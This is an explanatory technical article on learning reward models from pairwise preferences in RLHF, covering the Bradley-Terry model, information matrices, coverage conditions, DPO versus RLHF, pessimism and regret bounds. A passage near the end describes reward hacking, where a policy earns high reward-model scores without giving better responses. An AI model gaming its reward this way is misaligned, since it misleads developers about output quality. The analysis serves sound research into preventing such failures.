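# Exploration and Coverage in Learning Reward Models from Pairwise Preferences

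## How a reward model is learned from comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system, usually a language model, on people's judgments of its outputs. Developers use it when they cannot write a formula for what makes an output good, as with a clear explanation or a tactful reply. In most versions, people pick the better of two responses to the same prompt, which is easier than scoring either one. Developers then fit a reward model to these choices. The reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, and developers train the language model to produce responses for which that number is high.

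The reward model then scores many responses that nobody compared. The reliability of those scores depends on which pairs people compared, and researchers disagree about how to choose those pairs.

### One round

In this setting, a language model is a policy, a rule that gives each prompt a probability distribution over responses. Preference training starts from a reference policy, typically a model that developers have already fine-tuned on examples of good answers.

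The system receives a prompt, such as a request to explain the tides to a child, and samples two responses, A and B. An annotator reads both and picks A. The developers add this comparison to the earlier ones and refit the reward model on all of them. They then update the policy to favor responses that the new reward model scores highly, and the process repeats with the next prompt.

Real projects collect comparisons in batches. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, describes a team of about 40 contractors. To collect comparisons faster, the researchers asked them to rank between 4 and 9 responses per prompt; a ranking of 9 responses contains 36 pairwise comparisons. The cycle of comparing, refitting and updating could repeat indefinitely, with new comparisons collected on the current best policy. In practice, most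 of the comparisons came from the earlier supervised models and only some from policies that had already been through a round. Two contractors picked the same winner only about 73% of the time, so any model of their choices has to be probabilistic.

### The Bradley-Terry model

The usual choice is a model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. As Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, it gives every item a hidden positive strength, and an item's chance of winning a comparison is its own strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. An item of strength 3 beats an item of strength 1 three times in four. Writing each strength as the exponential of a reward r, which can be any number, turns this into

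P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a 50% chance. A reward difference of 1 gives 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or 73%. A difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 5 gives 99.3%. Each further unit multiplies the odds of winning by about 2.7.

(That 73% has nothing to do with the contractors' 73%. Two annotators who each pick the better response 73% of the time will agree with each other only about 61% of the time. If every pair were equally hard, the agreement rate in the InstructGPT data would correspond to a win probability of about 84% and a reward difference of about 1.6.)

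The Bradley-Terry model makes the strong assumption that all responses to a prompt lie on a single scale, so it cannot represent a cycle in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. Some theoretical work drops the hidden reward and estimates the win probabilities directly, but Bradley-Terry remains the standard for reward models.

### Fitting by maximum likelihood

Fitting means choosing the reward function under which the recorded choices were most probable. For a collection of comparisons, each with a prompt x, a winner and a loser, the log-likelihood of a candidate reward function r is

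ℓ(r) = sum over all comparisons of log σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser)).

If a candidate reward function scores the winner 1 unit above the loser, that comparison adds log 0.73, or −0.31, to the candidate's log-likelihood. If it scores the winner 1 unit below the loser, the comparison adds log 0.27, or −1.31. The maximum-likelihood estimate is the candidate with the highest total over all comparisons.

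Suppose annotators compare the same two responses 100 times and A wins 73 times. The estimated reward difference is log(73/27), or about 0.99. If A wins all 100 times, no finite estimate is best, because the likelihood keeps rising as the difference grows. Theorists avoid this by bounding the rewards in advance. For example, Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, search only among reward functions whose parameters stay below a fixed size.

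Developers usually build the reward model from a language model by adding a small layer that outputs one number, then train the whole model to raise the log-likelihood. According to Lambert, they most often make only one pass through the data, because further passes cause overfitting.

### Only differences can be learned

The log-likelihood depends only on the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt. Rewards of 3 and 2 give the same choice probabilities as rewards of 103 and 102, so we cannot distinguish them with any number of comparisons.

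The constant can also differ between prompts. A reward model could add 5 to the reward for every response to the tides prompt, and nothing for other prompts, without changing its predictions. So a reward of 4 on one prompt and 2 on another does not mean that the first response is better in any absolute sense. Developers often set the zero point by convention. For example, the InstructGPT team shifted its rewards so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged zero.

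Adding an amount to the reward that depends only on the prompt doesn't affect policy training, because the policy only has to choose among responses to the same prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that two reward functions that differ only in this way lead to the same optimal policy under the objective that RLHF normally uses.

### The KL-regularized objective

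That objective has two parts. One is the expected reward. The other is a penalty on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from the reference policy:

J(π) = expected reward under π − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The KL divergence is the average, over responses drawn from π, of log(π(response) / π_ref(response)). It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π puts more weight on responses that the reference policy rarely produces. The KL coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence. Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations still use this penalty as of 2026. One reason is that the reward model was trained on responses close to the reference policy and is least reliable far from it. The penalty also keeps the policy from collapsing onto one high-scoring answer.

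The policy that maximizes this objective has a closed form, often called the Gibbs policy:

π_opt(response) = π_ref(response) · exp(r(response)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to 1. The reference policy supplies a starting weight, and the reward multiplies it. Take two responses that the reference policy produces equally often, with a reward difference of 1. With β = 1 the better one gets 73% of the probability, and with β = 0.1 it gets more than 99.99%. Now suppose the reference policy produces the better response only 1% of the time. With β = 1 its share rises to just 2.7%. With β = 0.1 it rises to 99.5%.

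The symbols vary between papers and are easy to confuse. Wang, Hong and Wang (2026) write η for 1/β in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, so a small η there means a strong penalty, while Xiong and colleagues write η for β itself.

For a language model, Z is a sum over all possible texts, which nobody can compute, so developers have traditionally approximated the optimal policy with reinforcement learning. Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, solves the closed form for the reward, which equals β · log(π(response) / π_ref(response)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt and so cancels in every comparison. Developers can then put the language model's own probabilities into the Bradley-Terry likelihood and fit the policy directly to the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

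### Offline and online collection

Offline collection gathers all comparisons before training begins. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard version, in which both responses in each pair come from the reference policy. Such a dataset can lack the responses that the trained policy will later favor, which is a failure of coverage. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) shows that a policy trained on the maximum-likelihood reward can then fail even though the reward estimate converges.

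In online collection, the learner gathers comparisons over T rounds during training, and each round's policy helps decide what the annotator sees next. Sampling is on-policy when both responses come from the current policy. Lambert notes that practitioners use the term more loosely, for data from the current family of models.

Developers commonly combine existing comparisons with newly collected ones. Xiong and colleagues give the example of Llama 2, for which Meta started with 1.5 million open-source comparisons, kept them in the mix throughout, and added new ones roughly every week.

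### Greedy sampling and deliberate exploration

In greedy sampling, an online learner computes the policy that would be optimal if its current reward estimate were exactly right, then draws responses from that policy. It adds no bonus for uncertainty, even though the estimate is wrong in places. Xie and colleagues call this passive exploration when both responses in a pair come from that policy.

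In deliberate exploration, the learner chooses some responses partly because their reward is uncertain. The classic method is optimism: the learner adds a bonus to each response's estimated reward, larger where the data are less informative, and chooses responses by the total. With pairwise comparisons, the learner can also explore through its choice of the second response. Xiong and colleagues draw the first response greedily and, where existing data are sparse, choose the policy that generates the second so that the comparison is as uncertain as possible.

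"Greedy" can also mislead readers who know the word from bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options and sees only that option's reward. There the greedy choice is a single option. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, give a two-option example of how greedy choice can fail. Option 1 always gives a reward of 1/2. Option 2 gives a reward of 1 with probability 3/4 and otherwise 0, so it is better on average. The learner tries each option once and then always picks the one with the higher average reward so far. With probability 1/4, the single trial of option 2 gives 0, and the learner never picks it again. Its average reward per round is then 1/4 lower than if it picked option 2.

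Under a KL penalty, a greedy policy is still random, because the closed form above gives some probability to every response that the reference policy can produce. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) identifies this as a basic difference from ordinary bandits, where the optimal policy is normally deterministic. Suppose the options in the two-option example have equal reference probability and β = 1. After the unlucky first trial, the greedy policy still picks option 2 about 38% of the time, so the learner soon corrects its mistaken estimate. With β = 0.05, the policy picks option 2 only about once in 22,000 rounds. The amount of randomness therefore depends on β and on the reference policy.

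### Regret and sample complexity

Two yardsticks recur in the theory. Regret adds up the shortfall of every policy the learner used along the way:

Regret(T) = sum over rounds t = 1 to T of (J(π_opt) − J(π_t)).

Here J is the KL-regularized objective, so the benchmark is a stochastic policy that sometimes gives poor responses, and a learner that matches it has no regret. One alternative, the "temperature-zero regret" of *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026), depends only on the learner's top choice. Wu and colleagues count regret only for the policy being learned, so the comparison partner's responses add no regret, however bad they are.

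Theorists care mostly about how regret grows with the number of rounds. Leaving out constant factors, the growth rates compare as follows:

| Regret grows as | Total after 10,000 rounds | Average per round | Total after 20,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 10,000 | 1 | 20,000 |
| √T | 100 | 0.01 | 141 |
| log T | 9.2 | 0.0009 | 9.9 |

If regret grows as T, the learner keeps making mistakes of the same size, like the one stuck on option 1. With √T, the average mistake shrinks toward zero. With log T, nearly all the loss comes early, and the second 10,000 rounds add less than one unit. For ordinary bandits, Foster and Rakhlin show that every algorithm has regret of at least order √T on some problem, so a log T guarantee across all problems requires some further structure. These rates also omit constant factors, which can be enormous, and a log T bound multiplied by a million is useless at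 10,000 rounds.

Sample complexity is the number of comparisons a learner needs before it can output a policy whose shortfall is at most some small ε. It doesn't count the shortfall of the policies used along the way. Ignoring constants, reaching ε = 0.01 takes about 10,000 comparisons if the number grows as 1/ε², and about 100 if it grows as 1/ε. This is often the more natural measure for a developer who pays annotators and releases only the final model. Lambert puts the cost of a serious collection effort at hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars.

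There is no settled rule for choosing which response pairs to spend an annotation budget on. For Tülu 3, an open model from 2024, the developers deliberately included responses from the model they were training. A year later, the teams behind two other open models, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, paired responses from a large outside model with responses from a very small one, on the theory that the gap between the two responses matters more than where they come from. The problem is to decide which pairs to show the annotator for a given prompt, when the reward estimate has errors in unknown places and the number of questions is limited.

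## What a set of comparisons can and cannot determine

Suppose annotators compare response A with B, and response C with D, but never compare across the two pairs. However often they repeat these comparisons, we cannot tell from their choices whether A is better than C. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves a general version of this. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, unlimited data are guaranteed to give the right win probability only for pairs that the data contain.

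If annotators compare response A with B and B with C, adding the two reward differences gives the difference between A and C, even if no one compared them directly. But data for reward models rarely contain such chains. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that each response typically appears in only one comparison. Scoring N unrelated items from random pairs takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons, while a dataset that uses each response once has only N/2. The reward model therefore has to infer the rewards of some responses from comparisons of similar ones.

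### Features and feature differences

Theorists usually describe resemblance with features. A feature vector φ(x, y) lists d numbers for a prompt x and a response y, and a linear reward model gives each feature a weight:

r(x, y) = θ · φ(x, y).

For a language model, Zhu and colleagues take the features from the pre-trained network with its last layer removed, so θ holds the weights of a new last layer. This is a simplification, because the features also change when developers train the whole network.

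The reward difference between two responses is θ · z, where the feature difference z is the first response's feature vector minus the second's. A comparison gives information about θ only in the direction of z. If two responses are equally long, the annotator's choice gives no information about how length affects the reward, even if both responses are very long.

Comparisons can leave a weight undetermined without doing any harm. Zhu and colleagues give an example with two responses whose features are (1, 1) and (1, 0). The feature difference is (0, 1), so no number of comparisons between them can determine the weight on the first feature. But that weight doesn't affect the choice between the two responses, because both have the same amount of the first feature.

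### The information matrix

The precision of the estimate depends on how sharply the log-likelihood peaks. One comparison with win probability p adds a curvature of p(1 − p) · z zᵀ, where z zᵀ (the outer product) is the d-by-d table of products of the entries of z. Adding these up over all comparisons gives the information matrix:

I = sum over comparisons of p(1 − p) · z zᵀ.

With enough data, the errors in the estimated weights follow a normal distribution whose covariance is the inverse of I. The standard error of the estimated reward difference in a direction v is then

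se(v) = √(vᵀ I⁻¹ v).

If every feature difference in the data is perpendicular to v, the log-likelihood is flat in that direction and the data put no limit on the error.

Suppose that replies to the earlier request to explain the tides to a child vary in two ways: some give a concrete example, and some are in verse. A concrete example adds 0.2 to the true reward, and verse adds nothing. The dataset has 1,000 comparisons between replies that differ only in whether they give an example, and 10 between replies that differ only in whether they are in verse. In each comparison, the two replies are almost equally likely to be preferred, so p(1 − p) is about 0.25. The information about the weight on examples is therefore about 250, which gives a standard error of 1/√250, or about 0.06. The information about the weight on verse is about 2.5, which gives a standard error of about 0.6. Another 100,000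 comparisons between replies that differ only in whether they give an example would not reduce the standard error for verse.

Now the policy chooses between a prose reply with an example and a verse reply without one. The reference policy produces them equally often, and β = 0.1. Under the true rewards, the optimal policy chooses the verse reply 12% of the time. But if verse happens to win 6 of its 10 comparisons, its estimated weight is log(6/4), or 0.41, and the policy chooses the verse reply 89% of the time. Verse adds nothing to the true reward, yet it wins 6 or more of 10 comparisons about 38% of the time.

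The largest overestimate tends to grow with the number of features. If 20 worthless features each have only ten comparisons, the highest of the 20 estimated weights will average around 1.2, nearly twice the standard error. Policy training searches for high estimated reward, so it tends to find the features that the reward model overrates most.

### Why lopsided comparisons carry little information

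The weight p(1 − p) is also the slope of the logistic function at the reward difference. It is 0.25 at a difference of 0, 0.105 at 2, and 0.0066 at 5. For the same feature difference, one comparison between options with equal reward therefore provides as much information as about 2.4 comparisons at a reward difference of 2, or 38 at a difference of 5.

At a gap of 5, annotators pick the better response 99.3% of the time, and at a gap of 6, 99.8%. In 100 comparisons we expect less than one upset in either case, so the results hardly distinguish the two gaps. Gaps of 0 and 1 are much easier to tell apart, since they give about 50 and 73 wins. *Reviving The Classics* (2025), a paper on choosing comparisons for reward models, makes the same point with the example of a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about the strength of either.

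Comparisons from inattentive annotators provide even less information. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models inattention as a factor that shrinks the reward difference annotators respond to. The information in a comparison falls with the square of this factor, so annotators at half attention provide at most a quarter as much.

Pairing a strong response with a clearly weaker one can be more informative than pairing two evenly matched ones. Doubling the feature difference z quadruples z zᵀ, which can outweigh the flatter slope of the logistic curve. If a developer can scale the feature difference freely, the information about a single weight peaks at a reward gap of about 2.4, where the better response wins 92% of the time. Pukdee and colleagues also find that a reward function with larger margins between responses is easier to learn.

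### The maximum-likelihood bound

The standard errors above are large-sample approximations. Zhu and colleagues prove a bound for any number of comparisons n. It uses a simpler matrix without the slope weights:

Σ = (1/n) · sum over comparisons of z zᵀ.

When Σ has an inverse, the maximum-likelihood estimate θ̂ satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖θ̂ − θ‖_Σ ≤ C · √((d + log(1/δ)) / (γ² n)),

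where C is a fixed constant. The left side means √((θ̂ − θ)ᵀ Σ (θ̂ − θ)), which is the root-mean-square error in the estimated reward differences over the pairs in the dataset. The bound therefore guarantees accuracy on average for pairs like those people compared.

For a new direction v, the error is at most this bound multiplied by ‖v‖_Σ⁻¹ = √(vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v), which measures how poorly the dataset covers v. In the tides example, this multiplier is about 1 for the concrete example and 10 for verse, the same ratio as their standard errors.

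γ is the slope of the logistic function at the largest reward gap that the model allows. (The published lemma evaluates the slope at half that gap, but the proof uses the full gap.) If the largest gap is 5, γ is 0.0066. Because γ enters the bound squared, the bound requires about 1,400 times as many comparisons as it would if every pair were evenly matched. This number grows exponentially with the reward range R_max. Xie and colleagues describe this growth as intrinsic to the Bradley-Terry model and report that all earlier guarantees share it. But the information matrix weights each comparison by the slope at its own reward gap, not by the smallest slope. A dataset therefore needs the full number of comparisons only if its pairs really are that lopsided, which suggests that a learner could get by with fewer by choosing better-matched pairs.

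The bound also covers rankings that developers split into pairs, as the InstructGPT team did, though fitting each ranking as a whole is more efficient in large samples. The guarantee is weaker for nonlinear reward models because Zhu and colleagues' bound then includes an extra error term that does not shrink as n grows. They leave open whether a better analysis could remove it.

### Six ways to define coverage

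The multiplier ‖v‖_Σ⁻¹ applies to one dataset and one direction, but theorems usually need a condition that covers a whole policy, or many policies at once. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy et al., 2024) uses conditions based on how often the reference policy produces each response. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun et al., 2026) and *Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (Lee, Hong et al., 2026) base their conditions on features. Xie and colleagues ask how good the coverage could be with the best possible data.

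| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Global density ratio | π(response) / π_ref(response) is at most C for every policy π, every prompt and every response |
| Local coverage | The same limit, but only for policies within a set KL divergence of the reference policy |
| Single-policy coverage | The same limit, but only for the best policy |
| Feature-covariance coverage | In every direction, the features vary at most C times as much under the target policy as under the sampling policy |
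| Feature diversity | For some available sampling policy, the smallest eigenvalue of the average of φφᵀ is at least C_min |
| Coverability | Some distribution μ, not necessarily the reference policy, keeps π(response) / μ(response) at or below C for every policy in the class |

Bounding the density ratio by a constant C for every possible policy is extremely demanding. One such policy always gives the response that the reference policy produces least often, so C is at least 1 divided by that response's probability, and therefore at least the number of possible responses. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and responses of ten tokens, C is at least about 10⁴⁷. Theorists must restrict the class of policies to get a useful value.

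Local coverage excludes most of these extreme policies, but a policy within the KL limit can still make rare responses much more likely. With a KL divergence of 2, a policy can put 10% of its probability on a response that the reference policy produces once in 12.5 billion samples. Song and colleagues note that the density ratio can grow exponentially with the KL limit, and they assume that it stays reasonably small.

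Single-policy coverage is a weaker condition. The closed form of the optimal policy implies that its density ratio is at most exp(R_max/β), which is about 22,000 for a reward range of 1 and β = 0.1.

The feature conditions allow the learner to generalize across responses. Kim and colleagues define V(π) as the covariance of the features under a policy π, averaged over prompts. If both responses in a pair are drawn independently from π, the average of z zᵀ is 2V(π), so V(π) plays the role of Σ. Song and colleagues give an example in which three responses have features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1). Comparing the first two reveals the difference between the two weights, which is enough to rank the third even if it isn't in the dataset. They use this setting to explain how DPO can correctly raise the probability of a good response missing from the data while lowering the probability of both responses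 that annotators compared.

Feature diversity requires variation in every direction. Lee and colleagues state this condition for the features themselves, which suits their preference model because its win probabilities depend on products of the two responses' features. The condition is not enough under the linear Bradley-Terry model. A policy that gives one fixed response to each prompt can satisfy it, provided the responses vary enough between prompts. But if both responses in a pair came from that policy, they would be identical and the comparison would be useless. The learner needs diversity in the feature differences, meaning that the smallest eigenvalue of V(π) is at least C_min.

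The number of features, d, also limits C_min. If feature vectors have length at most 1, the d eigenvalues add up to at most 1, so C_min cannot exceed 1/d. Lee and colleagues are mainly interested in cases where 1/C_min is close to 1, which is possible under this length limit only when d is small.

Several of these conditions imply others:

- A global density ratio implies local coverage with the same C. Local coverage implies single-policy coverage if the KL limit is large enough to include the best policy.
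- A global density ratio also implies coverability, because the reference policy is one possible choice of μ.
- A limit on one policy's density ratio implies feature-covariance coverage of that policy, as Kim and colleagues show.
- Diversity in the feature differences implies feature-covariance coverage of every policy, with C at most 1/C_min when feature vectors have length at most 1.

None of these implications holds in reverse. Unlike the rest, coverability describes the policy class and not the data. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, and the reference policy produces one of them once in a million samples. The global density ratio is a million, but coverability is at most 2, because an even split between the responses would cover every policy. Low coverability means that a dataset with good coverage exists, but the learner may have no way to collect it from the reference policy.

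### Offline DPO and RLHF on the same data

Song and colleagues use these definitions to separate two methods that learn from the same fixed set of human comparisons. DPO trains only on the responses in that dataset. RLHF also samples responses from the policy during training and calculates the KL penalty on those samples. The sampling is "online" only in that the policy generates new responses, without anyone collecting new human labels.

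The paper's main result is that offline DPO needs a finite global density ratio, while local coverage suffices for RLHF. The counterexample for DPO has one prompt and three responses. The reference policy produces A and B but never C, so no comparison includes C. Suppose DPO does well where it has data, with the rewards implied by its policy only 0.05 too low for both A and B. With β = 0.1, this error multiplies each probability by exp(−0.05/0.1), or 0.61. The probabilities of A and B then add up to 61%, and the remaining 39% goes to C. Because the reference policy never produces C, the KL divergence from it is infinite, so the objective J is minus infinity.

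The comparisons cannot correct this, because the DPO loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of A and B, which is exactly right. A policy that put 99% on C could fit the comparisons equally well. Song and colleagues assume more accuracy than comparisons can guarantee, by ruling out large shared shifts in reward, and DPO still fails.

Real language models assign every text a nonzero probability, so the penalty is finite in practice. If the reference probability of C were 10⁻⁵⁰, the penalty for the misplaced 39% would be roughly 4.5 units of reward at β = 0.1, more than twenty times the value of a concrete example in the tides case. When a finite global ratio exists, DPO has a guarantee, but the possible shortfall grows in proportion to that ratio, which can be extremely large.

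RLHF avoids the failure because the penalty applies to whatever the policy produces. Suppose the learned rewards all lie between −R′ and R′. The trained policy must score at least as well on the learned objective as the reference policy, whose penalty is zero. It can gain at most 2R′ in reward over the reference policy, so its KL divergence from that policy is at most 2R′/β. Local coverage within that distance then limits the shortfall. The proof depends on the limit on learned rewards, which Song and colleagues defend by arguing that developers routinely clip or normalize rewards.

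This guarantee is never worse than DPO's, but it can be weak. With R′ = 1 and β = 0.1, the KL limit is 20, ten times the divergence that was enough for a policy to favor a one-in-12.5-billion response.

Song and colleagues also tested whether adding the missing penalty helps. Their hybrid method, HyPO, trains on the DPO loss and adds a KL penalty calculated on fresh, unlabeled samples from the policy. On a task of summarizing Reddit posts with a model of 2.8 billion parameters, GPT-4 preferred HyPO's summaries to the human-written references 50.5% of the time, against 44.4% for DPO. HyPO also had a lower KL divergence, 49 against 69. With a 1.4-billion-parameter model, HyPO's win rate was 46.4%, against 42.2% for DPO. PPO, the standard reinforcement learning method for RLHF, still had a higher win rate than HyPO.

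The same analysis bears on reward hacking, in which a policy earns high scores from the reward model without giving better responses. The verse reply is a small example. Song and colleagues argue that their result helps explain why methods that sample from the policy are less prone to reward hacking caused by thin coverage. These methods can still lead to reward hacking, because a KL penalty limits how far the policy moves but does not correct the reward estimate. Zhu and colleagues cite 2022 experiments by Gao and colleagues in which the true reward rose and then fell as policy training continued.

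### Pessimism

If a developer can't collect more comparisons, the standard theoretical remedy is pessimism. The learner subtracts a margin for error from each estimated reward and chooses the policy with the highest reward after the subtraction. The margin is larger where coverage is thinner. In the tides example, a margin of one standard error reduces the estimate for the concrete example from 0.2 to 0.14 and the estimate for verse from 0.41 to about −0.2, so the learner now ranks the concrete example higher.

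Zhu and colleagues prove that this can make the difference between success and failure. Their example has four responses and true weights of −1, 0.1 and 0.9:

| Response | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0) | −1 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 |

The dataset has n comparisons, of which n − 1 are between responses 1 and 2 and one is between responses 2 and 3. Response 2 is worse than response 3 by 1 unit of reward, but it has a 27% chance of winning their only comparison. If it wins, maximum likelihood gives the first feature a positive weight, and the learner chooses response 1 or 2, losing at least 1 unit of reward. Every additional comparison is between responses 1 and 2, so the expected loss stays above 0.1 however large n is.

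A pessimistic learner chooses response 4, which does not appear in any comparison. Responses 3 and 4 differ only in the second feature, as do responses 1 and 2, so the dataset measures that difference very well. Responses 1 and 2 depend on the first feature, which only one comparison measures, so they receive a large deduction. The pessimistic learner's loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

Pessimism also needs less coverage. Overestimating a response does no harm if the deduction is larger than the overestimate, so the learner only needs good data on the best policy. Zhu and colleagues show that the shortfall is at most the maximum-likelihood bound multiplied by the coverage term for the best policy's average features. They also prove that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor across all problems with the same coverage. For tasks with many steps, *When Does Trajectory-Level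 Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) gives a pessimistic method whose error depends on coverage of the best policy and shrinks as 1/√n.

This is hard to apply to a language model because neural networks, unlike linear models, have no explicit formula for the margin of error. Song and colleagues describe an earlier method with explicit pessimism as computationally intractable and hard to scale to language models. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty already serves a similar purpose to explicit pessimism.

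Song and colleagues conjecture that single-policy coverage is not enough for standard RLHF with its KL penalty, because the KL divergence can be modest even when the density ratio is enormous. A chi-squared penalty, which averages the density ratio itself rather than its logarithm, may do better. Lee and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Huang and colleagues showing that single-policy coverage is enough with this penalty. For the policy that puts 10% of its probability on a response with a one-in-12.5-billion chance under the reference policy, the KL divergence is 2, while the chi-squared divergence is over 100 million.

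### A limit on every offline method

Pessimism makes better use of a dataset but adds no information to it. Kim and colleagues prove a lower bound for any method that draws all its pairs from one fixed policy. In the worst case, the error in the estimated weights falls no faster than

√(coverage / n).

Coverage here is measured by C, the largest value of the feature-covariance factor over sampling policies within a given distance of the target policy. A larger C means poorer data. Reaching an error of ε takes on the order of C/ε² comparisons. If C is 1,000 and ε is 0.1, this is about 100,000 comparisons, ignoring constants and the number of features.

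The construction behind the bound uses a target policy that spreads its probability almost evenly over d responses, and a reference policy that nearly always produces the same one. If there are ten responses and the reference policy produces one of them about 1,100 times as often as each of the others, a given rare response appears only about 180 times in 100,000 pairs sampled from that policy. It would appear 20,000 times if the pairs were sampled evenly from the ten responses. Most of the 100,000 labels the learner collects are for pairs in which both responses are the same.

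The gap can grow quickly as the KL penalty weakens. In this construction, coverage is about exp(R), where R is the scale of the reward weights divided by β. Halving β doubles R and squares the coverage, so 1,100 becomes about 1.2 million. Earlier lower bounds showed that a learner may need about exp(R) samples to find the best response even once. Kim and colleagues show that coverage still slows the learner after that, as long as the pairs come from the original policy. Their bound no longer applies when the learner draws pairs from an updated policy.

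## How data pooled from past policies yield a regret bound

The lower bound of Kim and colleagues applies when every pair comes from one fixed policy. An online learner updates its policy each round, so by round t it has one comparison from each of t − 1 policies, and it fits the reward model to all of them. On average, these pooled data behave like a sample from the uniform mixture over past policies. To sample from this mixture, one picks a past policy uniformly at random and draws a pair the way the learner did in that policy's round.

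A reward model fit to data pooled from past policies is accurate on average under the mixture of those policies. But the next policy may favor responses that are rare in the mixture, and the reward model can be badly wrong about those. Regret proofs bound the total regret from these errors over many rounds, and the core argument is the same in papers that defend greedy sampling and papers that reject it.

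### The error on past data

Suppose the learner chooses among N candidate reward functions, one of which is the true one. A lemma of Xie and colleagues implies that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the maximum-likelihood choice satisfies

average squared error in win probability ≤ 2 log(N/δ) / (t − 1),

where the average is over pairs from the mixture. With a million candidates and δ = 0.01, log(N/δ) is 18.4. After 10,000 comparisons the bound is 0.0037, which corresponds to a typical error of 6 percentage points. A class a thousand times larger would raise that only to 7 points. The number of candidates matters so little because the chance that a wrong candidate still fits best falls exponentially as its errors add up over the comparisons.

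The comparisons are not independent, since each policy depends on the annotators' earlier choices. The proof still holds because it only requires that the next pair be a fresh draw from a known policy once the earlier data are fixed, and this condition is met.

Regret depends on rewards, so the proof must convert errors in win probability into errors in reward. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, reward differences lie between -1 and 1. The slope of the logistic function is at least 0.197 on that range, so the squared error in a reward difference is at most about 26 times the squared error in win probability. (Wu and colleagues' published lemma uses a factor of 2e, or about 5.4, but their argument requires the square of that number. The correction changes the constant but not the rate.) As in the offline bound, the conversion factor grows exponentially with the reward range.

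### From past policies to the next one

Suppose the mixture produces a certain response once in 10,000 draws, and the reward model overrates it by 1 unit. This adds only 0.0001 to the average squared error on past data. If the next policy always gives that response, the reward model's average squared error under that policy is 1. The proof therefore needs a coverage term that relates the error under the new policy to the error under the mixture.

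With linear rewards, this term has an explicit form. Let z be the feature difference of a new pair, and let

Λ = I + sum over earlier comparisons of z zᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix, which guarantees that Λ has an inverse. The error in the estimated reward difference for the new pair is then at most

B · u, where u = √(zᵀ Λ⁻¹ z).

B² is the total squared error on past data plus a constant. Since the average squared error shrinks like 1/t, the total hardly grows, and B stays nearly constant. The variation therefore comes mostly from u, which measures how new the pair's direction is. u is roughly the coverage multiplier from the offline bound divided by the square root of the number of comparisons.

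### The elliptical potential lemma

A learner can keep meeting new directions, but each one is new only once. The elliptical potential lemma makes this precise. If every feature difference has length at most 1, then for any sequence of T comparisons

u₁² + u₂² + … + u_T² ≤ 2d · log(1 + T/d).

Lee and colleagues take the lemma from a 2011 paper by Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári. In the proof, the determinant of Λ starts at 1, and each comparison multiplies it by 1 + u². The diagonal entries of Λ add up to at most d + T, so its determinant is at most (1 + T/d)^d. The product of the factors 1 + u² therefore has the same bound, and taking logarithms gives the lemma.

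Take the earlier replies about the tides, which differ either in whether they give a concrete example or in whether they are in verse. Suppose the learner makes six comparisons:

| Comparison | The replies differ in | u² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Example | 1 |
| 2 | Example | 1/2 |
| 3 | Example | 1/3 |
| 4 | Verse | 1 |
| 5 | Verse | 1/2 |
| 6 | Example | 1/4 |

The total is 3.6, below the lemma's limit of 5.5. After 1,000 comparisons of each kind, the total is 15, and another 1,000 of each kind add only 1.4.

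The lemma doesn't limit when the large values occur. The three comparisons about examples didn't make verse any less new, so the first comparison about verse could have come in round 900 and still produced a large value, or it might never have come.

### Where the square root of T comes from

The lemma concerns the pairs the learner compares, but regret measures the learner against the best policy, which may favor responses the learner has never tried. Every proof therefore needs a further step to connect the two. Under optimism, the learner's inflated estimate of its chosen policy's value is at least the best policy's true value, so the chosen policy falls short of the best by at most the amount of the overestimate. Wu and colleagues instead use the KL penalty, which limits the ratio between any two candidate policies' probabilities for the same response. The learner's own policy must therefore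 sometimes produce any response the best policy favors.

Suppose this step shows that the loss in each round is at most B · u. The lemma limits the sum of the squares of u, but the regret adds up u itself, and the square root of a small number is much larger than the number. If all comparisons are in one direction, u² falls as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and its total over 10,000 rounds is 9.8. The total of u is 198. For any sequence, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

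Regret(T) ≤ B · √(T · sum of u²) ≤ B · √(2dT · log(1 + T/d)).

The regret bound grows at the √T rate. The worst case is when the learner's errors are spread evenly over all rounds, because many small errors have a larger sum than a few large ones with the same sum of squares.

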